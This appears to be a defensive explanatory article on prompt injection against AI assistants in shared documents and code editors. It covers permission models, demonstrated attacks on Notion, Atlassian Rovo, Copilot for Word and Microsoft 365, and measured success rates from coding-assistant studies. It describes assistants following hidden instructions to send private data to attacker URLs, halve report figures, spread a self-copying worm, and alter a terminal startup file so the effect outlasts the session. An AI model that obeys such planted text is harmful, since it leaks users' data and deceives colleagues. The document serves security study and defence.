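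If a token later proves too narrow, the server should refuse the request and name the missing scope. The client then asks for a new token covering the missing scope and everything it had requested before, a process called step-up authorisation. Permissions can therefore accumulate as work continues. An injected instruction can also trigger a step-up, and Ann would then see a real service's genuine consent screen. Dissanayaka wants software to check at this point that the larger permission matches what the user set out to do, which OAuth itself cannot check.

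MCP's documents also use the term "confused deputy", but for a narrower problem. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) covers proxy servers that connect many clients to another service under one fixed identity. When a user first approves the proxy, that service may store a cookie to skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can register a new client with the proxy and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the service skips the consent screen because of the cookie, and the attacker receives a code that they can exchange for a token. The proxy can prevent this by getting the user's consent separately for each new client.

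That fixes a real vulnerability, but it doesn't solve Hardy's problem for an assistant. A client can follow every rule in the specification, use the right token for the right server, and still send a request that originated in a stranger's comment.

### Ann, Bob and the contractor

Suppose Ann and Bob share a project plan with an outside contractor, and all three can read and comment on it. Ann and Bob can also read their company's issue tracker, but the contractor can't. Ann's assistant can read the tracker and edit the plan. The contractor leaves a comment asking for the project's unresolved security issues to be listed in the plan's risks section. The next morning, Ann asks her assistant to work through the open comments.

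The contractor gets the tracker's data if all of these conditions hold:

1. The contractor's comment enters the assistant's context.
2. The assistant can query the tracker in the same session, with a token that covers those issues.
3. The model follows the comment.
4. The assistant puts the result somewhere the contractor can see it, such as the plan or a request to the contractor's server.
5. Nothing interrupts the sequence, such as an approval prompt that Ann declines.

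Ann can settle most of these in advance by changing what she connects and whom she shares with. She can't settle whether the model follows the comment, which depends on its training and the comment's wording. A comment that looks like an ordinary request can also cause the leak. An honest contractor might ask for the same list to plan around the risks, and a helpful assistant would leak it too.

The access controls on the plan and the tracker raise no objection at any point:

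| Step | Whose access the service checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor comments on the plan | The contractor's | Allowed |
| The assistant reads the plan and its comments | Ann's | Allowed |
| The assistant reads the security issues | Ann's | Allowed |
| The assistant adds the list to the plan | Ann's | Allowed |
| The contractor opens the plan | The contractor's | Allowed |

Each of these decisions is correct. For each request, per-file access control determines only whether the account may perform that action on that file. The leak occurs because the two files have different sets of readers, and no check compares those sets.

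A rule that did compare them would have the editor keep a set of the people allowed to see everything the assistant has read in the session, and permit a write only if every reader of the destination is in that set. Suppose the plan's readers are {Ann, Bob, contractor} and the tracker's are {Ann, Bob}. Once the assistant has read both, the set is their intersection, {Ann, Bob}. The contractor can read the plan but isn't in the set, so the editor would block a write to the plan.

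This rule is sound but awkward in practice. Ann may well want to tell the contractor that a particular issue is fixed, and that is her decision, so the editor would need another dialog to let her override the rule. It would also need the tracker's list of readers, and it would have to repeat the comparison whenever somebody shared the plan with a new person.

The other option is to intervene before the assistant queries the tracker. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which broadly means that untrusted input doesn't influence trusted actions. For the plan, this would mean the editor refuses tracker queries once the assistant has read text from anyone without tracker access. The attack would then fail even if the comment fooled the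 model. But so would an ordinary request from Ann to answer the contractor's questions using the tracker.

Bob's access to the plan increases the risk, because the comment stays there after Ann has finished and Bob's assistant may read it too. If Bob handles payroll and his assistant can open the salary files, instructions in the comment to retrieve them could succeed with Bob's assistant where they would have failed with Ann's. The contractor can therefore try to obtain anything that any collaborator's assistant can read.

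### Which account should the assistant use?

In the example, Ann's assistant uses Ann's access. An editor could also run the assistant with the document owner's access, or give it its own account. The results differ most when the contractor can use the assistant too. In this table, Ann owns the plan, and the assistant's own account has no access to the tracker.

| The assistant acts as | The contractor asks it about the tracker | Ann asks it to work through the comments |
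|---|---|---|
| The person asking | The tracker refuses | It can read the tracker, and the comment may steer it |
| The document's owner | It can read the tracker for the contractor | It can read the tracker, and the comment may steer it |
| Its own restricted account | The tracker refuses | It can't read the tracker, even if Ann wants it to |

In a shared document, the natural choice is for the assistant to use the permissions of the person asking. This prevents people from using the assistant to get around their own permissions, and the service can keep its existing access rules. It does not protect against injection through shared text, because an attacker can benefit from whatever the most privileged user can see.

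Acting as the owner is convenient because everyone gets the same answers and only one person has to connect an account. It is also the option closest to Hardy's compiler. Unless another part of the editor checks who is asking, the contractor can get the owner's data just by asking a question, without hiding an instruction. This is a poor design for anything beyond data that every user may see.

Giving the assistant its own account puts a firm limit on the damage an injected instruction can do. OAuth has long supported this. Hardt describes a program that gets a token on its own behalf, for resources it controls or by prior arrangement. If an administrator lets the assistant read only one project's files, an injected instruction can't make it read any others. It is harder to decide what the account should include. If it can read only what all three collaborators can read, the assistant can't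 leak one person's files to another, but it also can't answer questions about the tracker. If the administrator adds the tracker so that the assistant can answer Ann's questions, the contractor can get the same answers.

### Permissions in ChatGPT Sites

In ChatGPT Sites, whose permissions a request uses depends on the kind of access. Requests to connected apps use the permissions of the person asking. According to OpenAI's *Managing ChatGPT Sites for your workspace*, a Site can use connected apps only if it is private to a workspace (an organisation's shared ChatGPT account). Each visitor must belong to the workspace and approve access through their own connected account, and their existing permissions in the app still apply. The Site also needs each visitor's approval to make changes in an app.

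Suppose Ann builds a Site with a dashboard of open issues and shares it. Sharing doesn't give anyone else the use of her account, so Bob sees only the issues he has permission to see. Ann can invite the contractor as an external viewer, but external viewers can't use connected apps on a Site, so the contractor can't query the tracker through it. Administrators can also switch off an app's plugin for all Sites. By default, available plugins are on in Business workspaces and off in Enterprise ones.

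Scheduled tasks can't use the approvals that visitors give. This restriction is sensible, because a nightly job with every visitor's access could act on behalf of the whole company. But an owner who wants fresh figures each morning then needs another source. OpenAI tells owners to check that a task can reach the database or other supported connection it needs. Ann might store a key to the tracker among the Site's secrets, which are credentials that the Site's code can use. The Site would then have its own access to the tracker, and whoever wrote its code would decide how to use that access.

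Several people may be able to write that code, because an owner can make any active member of the workspace an editor. Editors can inspect the Site's live database and publish code that uses its secrets and storage. After the owner first publishes the Site, editors can publish updates without asking. Suppose Ann's key gives access to the whole tracker, but Bob's own account covers only his team. As an editor, Bob could publish a version of the dashboard that displays everyone's issues. Only Ann can manage the secrets in the Site's settings, but Bob doesn't need to see the key to use it. As with the compiler and the billing file, the Site would use its own authority to carry out his instructions.

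Bob might also do this unintentionally. Editors change a Site by telling ChatGPT what they want, and if ChatGPT reads a document with a hidden instruction while it works, the instruction may influence the code. OpenAI advises owners to give edit access only to trusted collaborators. This is good advice, but a trusted collaborator can still give ChatGPT a file that contains a hidden instruction. Ann runs a similar risk when she builds and previews the Site, because ChatGPT uses her available connections. If she starts from the shared project plan, ChatGPT will again have both the contractor's comment and her access to the tracker.

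The database can undo some of the separation between visitors. If the Site's code saves what it reads from a visitor's connected account, every editor can look at the saved copy. By agreeing to let the Site use the data, the visitor has in effect let Ann and Bob read it. Restoring an earlier version of the Site would not delete the saved copy, because it brings back the old code but leaves the database unchanged.

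Some Sites can also reach a service on a company's private network through what OpenAI calls a tunnel. The service's own access controls still apply, but how much they protect depends on whether the service can tell visitors apart. If it treats the whole Site as one user, every visitor gets that user's access, limited only by what the Site's code shows. To make such a Site public, both the owner and the person publishing it need a special permission, and the workspace must allow public publishing. OpenAI asks the owner and publisher to check first what visitors will be able to see and do.

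### Pages and synced apps

A request in a Page in ChatGPT's Space also uses the permissions of the person asking, since each collaborator works through their own ChatGPT. Sharing a Page doesn't give collaborators access to each other's private chats or memory, so Bob can't use a shared Page to search Ann's old conversations. If the project plan were a Page, though, the contractor's comment would pose the same danger, because Ann's ChatGPT could still copy something from its memory or her tracker into the Page.

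Ann might disconnect the tracker before she lets ChatGPT work through comments from outsiders. This removes ChatGPT's access to the tracker only if that access came solely through her account. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that an administrator can also have ChatGPT index selected content from a service in advance. This synced content has separate controls from live connections, so restricting what an app can do directly doesn't necessarily limit what ChatGPT retrieves from the index. The sync can also continue for other authorised users after one person disconnects. Existing chats, saved files and memories remain after disconnection, so ChatGPT may still have access to tracker data it has already read.

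## What have attacks on document editors achieved?

Ann and the contractor are invented, but researchers have carried out similar attacks on real products. They hid text in a file and gave the file to an assistant with an ordinary request. The assistants in Notion and Atlassian's products sent private data to an attacker's server. The assistant in Microsoft Word sent no data out, but it halved the figures in a report and copied the hidden text into it, so the report could infect later documents.

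All of these were demonstrations, in which the researchers played both the attacker and the victim.

### Notion 3.0

Notion is an online workspace where teams keep documents and databases. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added agents that can draft documents, update databases and run on a schedule. A day after the release, Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* passed on a report by Abi Raghuram of CodeIntegrity, who had made an agent leak a client list.

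The attacker controlled a single PDF. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025), it looked like a customer feedback report but contained text hidden in white on a white background. The hidden text resembled an internal work instruction and presented the attacker's server as one of the company's own systems. The user uploaded the PDF and asked the agent to summarise it. The agent could read the team's workspace, including the client list, and use a web search tool.

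The agent joined the clients' names and the annual revenue from each into one string. It added the string to a web address on the attacker's server, then gave that address to the search tool as a query. The server logged the data from the request. If each client's entry took up about 30 characters, an address of 2,000 characters could hold around 60 entries, so one request could leak a small company's whole client list.

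The data reached the attacker directly because Notion's search tool accepted full web addresses. Willison suggested removing that feature as a short-term fix. The agent might still have followed the hidden text, but it could not have sent data to the attacker's server this way. Willison also warned that Notion's connections to services such as Gmail and GitHub could open other routes, and that the users who decide whether to enable them are unlikely to understand the danger.

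The Decoder, summarising CodeIntegrity's report, describes the lethal trifecta as agents, tool access and long-term memory. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, uses Willison's own definition, which fits this attack better. The attack happened within one request and did not depend on long-term memory, so switching memory off would not have reduced a company's exposure.

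CodeIntegrity's attack succeeded against an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, which was among the strongest models available at the time. Notion now warns customers that smaller models may be more vulnerable to prompt injection, and reasonably suggests larger ones for work with sensitive data or outside files, though strong models can also fail.

Notion responded on September 22, 2025, telling The Decoder that it had improved its detection of injected instructions, including those hidden in attachments. It said users would also have to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opened it, and administrators could switch off agents' web access.

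The rule about links is probably the more dependable of these changes, because it works even if nobody has noticed the injection. A detector has to recognise hostile text, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until the detector misses it. Under the current link rule, according to Notion's *Custom Agents security features*, an agent pauses for confirmation when it generates an address that wasn't in the user's original prompt. In CodeIntegrity's attack, the address came from the PDF and the client list, so the user would have had a chance to refuse. But a dialog helps only if the software waits for the answer. *Notion AI* (hapticpaper, 2026) relays a PromptArmor finding that Notion saved an edit, and the browser loaded an image in it, before the user had responded.

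Custom Agents, which teams can set up for particular jobs, also have permissions separate from those of the people who use them. Notion warns that an agent may give someone information they couldn't open directly. For example, a junior employee with no access to the client list could upload a poisoned PDF to an agent that does have access, and the agent could then leak the list. Notion's customers therefore need to consider the agent's access as well as the employee's when they judge how much damage an injected instruction could do.

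Notion compares its safeguards to email phishing filters, which work in most situations but not all. Schneier wrote that no existing AI agents were secure against these attacks, and that Notion was not unusual in releasing agents anyway.

### Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across its issue tracker, Jira, and its shared document editor, Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a 2026 attack that sent the contents of both to an outside server, even though an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation.

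The attacker controlled a document called "Backlog Guide", which contained a hidden instruction. Someone with too many open tickets might find such a file online. The user uploaded it and asked Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo could read the user's tickets and Confluence documents, as well as anything available through its connectors.

Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, as the request required. It then followed the hidden instruction, added what it had found to an address on the attacker's website, and opened it. The tickets and documents appeared in the website's logs. No approval prompt appeared, and a user who reopened the chat later would have seen sensible suggestions for their tickets and no sign of the theft. Most of the leaks in Lan and colleagues' tests were just as hard to spot from the assistant's answer.

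PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", meaning that nobody had to approve an action or follow a link, though the user still had to upload the file. PromptArmor points out that the instruction could also have come from a web page, a connector or a support ticket. A support ticket is probably the most worrying source, because customers can write one and staff may routinely ask Rovo to read it.

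The administrator's setting failed because Rovo had separate tools for searching the web and opening pages. Switching off web search removed only the search tool, so Rovo could still open pages. The attacker did not need a search, because the hidden text already contained the address.

Switching off "web search" did not stop Rovo from contacting outside websites, though an administrator may reasonably think it would. A setting that blocked all requests to outside servers, whichever tool made them, would have done so. Atlassian could also have limited which addresses Rovo opened. According to PromptArmor, Rovo had no protection against opening an address it had just composed. OpenAI's crawler check for ChatGPT would probably have stopped this request, since the crawler would never have found an address containing the company's private tickets.

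Repairing that tool might not be enough, because Rovo also displays images from addresses in its answers, which PromptArmor lists as another way for data to get out. An administrator can check both routes without relying on the names of the settings by asking Rovo to open a page, and then to display an image, on a server the company owns. If either request appears in the server's logs, Rovo can still send data out.

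PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on May 23. Atlassian thanked the researchers and assigned a case number, but did not respond when they followed up several times over more than two months. PromptArmor published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable. The evidence is fairly detailed, with screenshots of the disabled setting and of the stolen data in the attacker's logs. But it comes from the firm that made the discovery, and Atlassian neither confirmed nor disputed it in its reply.

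### Copilot for Word

Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Word can draft or edit a document using other files as sources. In *Context Collapse, Part 3*, data scientist Håkon Måløy (2026) showed that a hidden instruction in a source file could make Copilot alter the new document and then copy the instruction into it. Måløy published the attack on July 28 but withheld the instruction's exact wording.

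The attacker controlled one source document, which in the demonstration was a fake market analysis with the instruction in white text at the bottom. The user asked Copilot to write a report from it. A user can start the attack by attaching the poisoned file, but Copilot can also find it by itself while searching the victim's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. Copilot needed access only to the source and the report it was writing.

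One full cycle could go like this:

1. An employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that an attacker has compromised the site and hidden an instruction in the file.
2. The employee asks Copilot to draft a quarterly financial report and gives it the analysis as a source.
3. The software removes font colours and sizes before passing the text to the model. The hidden instruction now looks like any other text.
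4. The model follows the instruction and halves the figures in the report.
5. It also copies the instruction into the report and hides it there.
6. The employee saves the report and shares it with the rest of the company.
7. A colleague uses the report as a source for another document, and Copilot reads the hidden instruction again.

The attacker's original file is no longer needed after the first report, because that report contains its own copy of the instruction.

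A model would not normally add invisible text to a financial report, but the instruction gave a reason for doing so. According to Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*, the instruction presented the copying as a way to track sources and the hiding as formatting for readability. Both are plausible requests for a business document. Copilot followed the instruction without telling the user.

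Removing the formatting also made the attack easier. White text on a white page strongly suggests that someone wants to hide something, but the model received the words without their color. Software could look for hidden text before the formatting is removed, but it would miss an instruction in ordinary black type in the middle of a long appendix, where few people would read it.

Måløy calls the attack a worm, the usual name for malicious software that copies itself from one place to another. An earlier AI worm, Morris II, spread between email assistants and could steal personal data. According to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, Morris II's creators tested it only in a controlled environment, not on a publicly available email assistant. Måløy's attack, by contrast, worked in a widely used commercial product. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming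 through Word*, described it as a way to upgrade prompt injection against Word into a full self-replicating worm.

The attack differs from an ordinary computer virus because the file contains no program. The security vendor Gridinsoft notes in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that the demonstration installed no malware, and that nobody had shown the attack starting when a user merely opened or shared the document. Copilot has to read the document as part of a task. Someone who never uses Copilot could therefore keep an infected report for years without harm, then send it to a colleague who uses Copilot.

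### Microsoft's fixes

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft in March and sent the company the exact wording, videos, and instructions for reproducing the result. He had planned to wait 90 days before publishing but waited 144.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Måløy reports the attack |
| March 31 | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on a fix |
| April 3 | Microsoft releases a new editing mode, "Edit with Copilot", as the first fix |
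| April 9 | Måløy confirms that his original wording no longer works, then succeeds with a new version |
| April 10 | Microsoft opens a second case |
| June 8 | Microsoft asks him to delay publication until July 15 |
| July 14 | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 as the second fix |
| July 15 | Måløy reproduces the worm with GPT-5.6, an even newer model |
| July 28 | He publishes |

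The new editing mode stopped the attack that Måløy had reported. On the day he confirmed this, he got Copilot to manipulate financial figures by rewording the instruction. The upgrade to GPT-5.5 was a broader attempt at a fix, since it changed the model that follows or refuses the instruction. Måløy's successful attack a day later used GPT-5.6, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would have responded. But he also reported that the attack had worked with all of Microsoft's current mitigations in place.

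The fixes may still have helped. In Gridinsoft's view, they made the original attacks harder but did not remove the underlying weakness. Måløy kept his wording private, so a new attacker would have to find wording that still works. It is also impossible to tell from one successful attempt whether the attack works nearly every time or only once in fifty. Microsoft would not have solved the problem in either case, but an attack that usually fails would have trouble spreading.

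Måløy published before Microsoft had a dependable fix. After the test on July 15, he offered Microsoft another two weeks, according to Telepolis. He then decided that keeping quiet wouldn't make organisations any safer, because they couldn't protect themselves from a risk they didn't know about. Telepolis reported that another fix was in preparation.

Until Microsoft had a fix, he advised users to treat outside documents as untrusted, check them before giving them to Copilot, and review the results before reusing or sharing them. White text won't show up on the screen, but pasting the document into a plain text editor removes the formatting and shows roughly what the model will read. Checking the figures against their original source is slower but would catch the damage even if the hidden text went unnoticed.

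Måløy also proposed that generated documents include a record of their sources and of the model's changes. This would help a company work out which reports came from an infected file, though it wouldn't prevent an infection.

### How the worm spreads without a network connection

People spread an AI worm in Word documents when they email an infected file, put it in a shared folder or use it as the starting point for a new report. As IlSoftware.it's *Un worm AI può propagarsi attraverso i documenti Word* explains, the file opens no network connections and runs no code on the computer, so it can't send itself to anyone. Because the attack needs no outbound request to the attacker's server, the worm could spread through a company's own documents even if the company blocked every unknown website.

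The attacker receives no data this way. They benefit only if the false figures help them, for example by making a supplier look cheaper or a rival look weaker, or if they want to do damage. People would probably soon notice the halving in Måløy's demonstration, because sales of 8 million would become 1 million after being copied through three infected reports and halved in each. Smaller changes would be harder to notice.

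The attack is more effective when people work together because they trust their colleagues' documents. An employee might hesitate over a market analysis from an unfamiliar website but readily reuse a report from the finance department. After one cycle, the hidden instruction is in a trusted internal report. Access controls don't help because each employee is allowed to edit the document they're working on, and the attacker doesn't need access to any of the later documents.

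How far the worm spreads depends on how often people reuse infected files and how often the attack works when they do. If people use each infected document as a source for four new ones and the attack succeeds half the time, each infected document produces two more on average (4 × 0.5 = 2), and the fifth round alone produces 32. If the attack succeeds only one time in five, each infected document produces 0.8 more on average, and the outbreak dies out after about five infected documents, including the first.

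These numbers are invented, but they show why a partial fix can be useful. A model can stop a worm from spreading without resisting every attempt, though it must resist more often when people reuse the document more. If a hundred people start from the same infected template, the attack must succeed less than 1% of the time for each document to produce fewer than one new infection on average. Copilot's ability to choose files from OneDrive makes this worse, because an infected report can become a source without anyone selecting it.

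Cleaning up is also difficult. Even if an administrator deletes the market analysis and the reports that came from it, the documents that other people have since written from those reports remain unchanged. An administrator who knows the hidden wording could search for it, but would miss any copies that the model had rephrased.

### ReLeak and files that send data

Files that Copilot created have also leaked data through the network. On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs published three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. All three start with an email, but one used documents to get the data out. The same researchers had earlier found EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Copilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

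The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to open it. When Copilot processed the email during an ordinary request, it followed the instructions, collected confidential information that the employee could access, and put it into a web address inside a new file. Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files. Microsoft's background software then opened the address, which sent the data to the attacker. This could happen after the chat had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The researchers made the attack work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

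Saving a file here caused an outbound request, although saving normally looks safe because it puts data in the company's own storage. Neither Copilot nor the employee made the request directly, so an approval prompt for Copilot's web requests might never have appeared. To judge whether an assistant can safely write files, an administrator also needs to know what other software does with those files.

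Microsoft fixed the document attack on November 11. Cato knew of no customers who had been affected.

### How often do these attacks happen?

The demonstrations don't show how many real thefts have occurred. That number depends on how often attackers plant hidden instructions, how often an assistant reads them while it has access to something valuable, and how often the attack then works. A demonstration shows that an attack can work on a particular product at a particular time. That is a good reason for the vendor to fix the product, but it gives a company little idea of its chances of being attacked next year. Schneier's claim that no AI agent is secure is also about whether attacks are possible, not how common they are.

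Researchers also choose conditions that favour their attacks. They can try many wordings before publishing one, and they pick the request that makes the assistant read the file. Some also benefit commercially when customers worry about such attacks. PromptArmor sells a product for managing the risks of AI suppliers, and Cato is part of a company that sells network security. This commercial interest doesn't make their findings false, and Microsoft patched the flaws that Cato reported. Vendors also aren't always alarmist. Gridinsoft, another security vendor, told readers that Måløy's report contained no public evidence of anyone using the worm against a real organisation.

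Other accounts misreport demonstrations as real crimes. Aviatrix, another security vendor, describes the Notion case as an incident in which "threat actors" stole confidential business data, but The Decoder describes it as a demonstration staged by CodeIntegrity. Incident counts based on such summaries would include a theft that never happened.

Public databases can have the same problem. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, concerns a flaw that the security company Varonis discovered and Microsoft patched. The explanation of the entry's label nevertheless treats the attack as having directly caused harm by stealing data. A rise in entries like this could mean that criminals are attacking more often, or only that researchers are finding and publishing more flaws.

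The lack of known victims isn't very reassuring, however, because victims of these attacks might never find out. The Rovo chat looked normal after the theft, and the Word report contained text that its readers couldn't see. Administrators would be more likely to notice an attack if they checked records of what the assistant did. Notion says it keeps complete audit logs of its agents' actions, so a customer could search them for web addresses that an agent opened but no user had supplied. Vendors could run similar checks across all their customers to get a much better idea of how common these thefts are.

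## Why are code editors more exposed?

The attacks on Notion and Rovo extracted data through tools that could open web addresses, and the vendors could restrict those tools. A coding assistant can usually run terminal commands too, and a single command can read a file, encode its contents and send them to a server. Restricting the assistant's web tools does little to prevent data theft if it can start almost any program on the computer.

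The commands that an assistant runs in a code editor normally have the developer's own permissions, on a computer that is likely to hold credentials. Programs need keys to reach databases and cloud services, and developers often keep these in a settings file inside the project or in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Keys for logging in to other machines are usually in a standard folder. An attacker can therefore often guess where to find credentials through a code editor, whereas stealing a password through Copilot in Word depends on somebody having written it in a document.

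Installing packages is also routine. A package is a bundle of other people's code, and many package managers let it run commands during installation. An injected instruction to install an attacker's package can therefore lead to the attacker's code running, and the install command looks like dozens the developer has seen before.

### Project files that the assistant treats as instructions

A code project contains some files that exist to instruct the assistant, whereas it is often unclear whether an assistant should act on a note in a shared report. A rule file, for example, lists a team's conventions, such as how to name files and which libraries to use, and the editor adds these to the assistant's context. Many developers download rule files instead of writing their own. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used rule files from a public GitHub collection with more than 33,000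 stars in its tests.

Agent skills are similar files with instructions for particular jobs. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that publishing a skill requires only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review.

Connector settings can be even more dangerous. If an MCP server runs on the developer's computer, the settings file contains the command that starts it. Anyone who can add an entry to that file can choose a program for the editor to run.

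Attackers can also reach an assistant through issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a public project. Some teams have an assistant sort new issues automatically. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes an attack called PromptPwnd, in which an issue's title could make Gemini CLI, Google's terminal assistant, leak secrets into a log. Even a file's name can carry an instruction, as in a flaw in the editor Windsurf.

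Training a model to ignore instructions in data helps less in code editors, because developers want it to follow their rule files. The model has to judge whether each rule is plausible for that project, and a rule like "run this check first" often is.

### From a cloned repository to a command

Suppose Bob finds a project template on GitHub and clones it, which means downloading a copy of the whole project. An attack through its rule file could go like this:

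1. The attacker publishes the template with a long rule file. Most of it is sensible advice on formatting, but one passage describes a debugging task to complete before any other work.
2. Bob opens the template in his editor, which adds the rule file to the assistant's context.
3. Bob asks the assistant to refactor the code, meaning to reorganise it without changing what it does.
4. The model treats the debugging task as one of the project's requirements. It makes a tool call with a command that searches for keys and sends them to the attacker's server.
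5. If Bob allows commands to run automatically, the editor runs it. Otherwise, the editor shows him the command and waits.
6. The assistant refactors the code.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with Cursor, a code editor built around an AI assistant. Cursor generated a message saying it would look for API keys, which programs use as passwords, and send them to a server for debugging. It then issued the commands to do so. In a second demonstration, GitHub Copilot downloaded outside content and changed a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, so the effect could outlast the session.

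The attacker doesn't have to write the command or anticipate how the computer is set up, as they would with an ordinary malicious script. In many of the researchers' tests, the rule file only described a task, and the assistant worked out how to do it on that computer. When the task was to find cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the users' home folders.

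### How AIShellJack measured these attacks

Liu and colleagues built AIShellJack, a framework for measuring how often poisoned rule files work. Its 314 attack tasks come from a public library of security tests and cover 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers removed words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration" from the task descriptions because a real attacker wouldn't state the purpose.

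They added each task to five rule files and paired each file with an open-source project. A script opened the project in an editor, asked the assistant to refactor the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands it ran in the next three minutes.

The main tests used Cursor 1.2.2 in "Auto" mode, which chooses a model for the user. On one project, the researchers also tested Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both Cursor and GitHub Copilot. There were 2,826 runs in total, one for each combination. Both editors ran every command without asking for approval, so the results measure how often the assistant tried to carry out an attack when nobody could stop it. This setting was realistic for the many developers who switch approvals off.

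An attack counted as a success if the assistant ran a command that matched at least a fifth of the expected command's parts, or any part that wasn't routine setup. This rule was loose, but two of the researchers checked 339 runs by hand and found the automatic verdicts 99.1% accurate. They also found that 89.6% of successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If that share applies to the highest success rate, 84.1%, the assistant completed the attack in about 75% of those runs.

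In Auto mode, the success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. By category, the averages were:

| Attack category | What the attacker wants | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A way into the system | 3 | 93.3% |
| Discovery | Information about files, accounts and networks | 56 | 91.1% |
| Impact | Damage or disruption | 20 | 83.0% |
| Command and control | Communication with the compromised machine | 17 | 80.0% |
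| Collection | Data gathered for later theft | 20 | 77.0% |
| Execution | Running the attacker's code | 30 | 75.3% |
| Privilege escalation | Greater permissions | 38 | 71.5% |
| Credential access | Passwords and keys | 39 | 68.2% |
| Defence evasion | Avoiding detection | 113 | 67.6% |
| Persistence | Access that survives a restart | 37 | 62.7% |
| Exfiltration | Data sent out | 9 | 55.6% |

The task counts add up to 382 because some tasks belong to more than one category. Discovery may score so highly because listing files or environment variables looks like ordinary debugging. It also does little harm until the results leave the computer. Exfiltration had the lowest rate, but with only nine tasks, its results varied widely, from two successes on one project to seven on two others.

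The editor made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. With Claude 4 Sonnet, they succeeded in 69.1% of runs in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 41.1% in Copilot and either 73.9% or 76.8% in Cursor (the researchers give both figures). The models were the same in both editors, so the software and standing instructions around them must account for much of the gap. Claude had the lower rate in Cursor and Gemini had the lower rate in Copilot, so it is hard to rank the models separately from the editor.

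The attacks also worked when the user hadn't asked the assistant to follow the poisoned file. Liu and colleagues repeated 20 of the collection attacks with different requests. The original request led to 15 successes, and a version that didn't mention the rules led to 18. Asking the assistant to rewrite the project's README, its introductory page, also led to 18.

The wording of the injected text mattered much more than its position in the file. None of the 20 attacks succeeded without the heading that made the task compulsory, but 19 succeeded when the researchers moved the full text to another part of the file. They used plain wording and didn't try to disguise it.

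Liu and colleagues also had the assistant write the malicious commands into the program's source code, to see whether blocking the terminal would be enough. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the file contained the malicious pattern. Those commands could run the next time the developer started the program, without the assistant asking to use the terminal.

### Poisoned tools and error messages

The 2026 follow-up by Liu and colleagues repeats these results without new measurements. Two other studies from 2026 tested text that reaches the assistant while it works.

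Huang and colleagues studied tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the description of a connector's tool. They tested four malicious tools on seven products in November 2025. One appeared to add two numbers, but its description included instructions to copy the contents of private files into an extra text field. The other three were designed to record the user's activity, create a misleading link, and download and run a script. The researchers graded each result as safe, partial or unsafe and did not measure success rates.

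Cursor did worst and was unsafe in all four tests, although in the file test the user approved the tool call without being warned of the risk. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue refused to read the private files, but Cline, an assistant that works inside the editor VS Code, ran the downloaded script, as Cursor did.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each product, because the products used different models. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cline ran it alongside grok-code-fast-1. Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, and Cursor used its default selection. Many of the refusals came from the model's training rather than a check in the product. Cursor might have done better with a competitor's model, and a product that looked safe might do worse with a different one. None of the seven products systematically scanned tool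 descriptions for malicious instructions.

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that put instructions in error messages. A coding agent had to repair a small to-do list application that depended on a server controlled by the attacker. When the agent ran a test, the server returned an error along with a supposed repair step. The agent can't simply ignore error messages, because it needs them to find the fault. But sending an error message doesn't give the server's operator any right to the agent's local files, so this is another case of the confused deputy problem.

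The researchers tried ten attacks in four programming languages on GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-coder and Codestral-2508. All five ran in a simple research program called mini-swe-agent. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. For three of the attacks, the researchers also placed exactly the same text in different parts of the workflow:

| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
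|---|---|---|
| A debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message caused by its own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The injected text was written as repair advice, so it suited an error message best, which may explain part of this difference. The low rates for documents don't contradict the high ones in AIShellJack, which placed forceful text in rule files. Those files are meant to direct the assistant, while a debugging document is reference material. Both studies suggest that an injected instruction works best where instructions to the assistant would normally appear.

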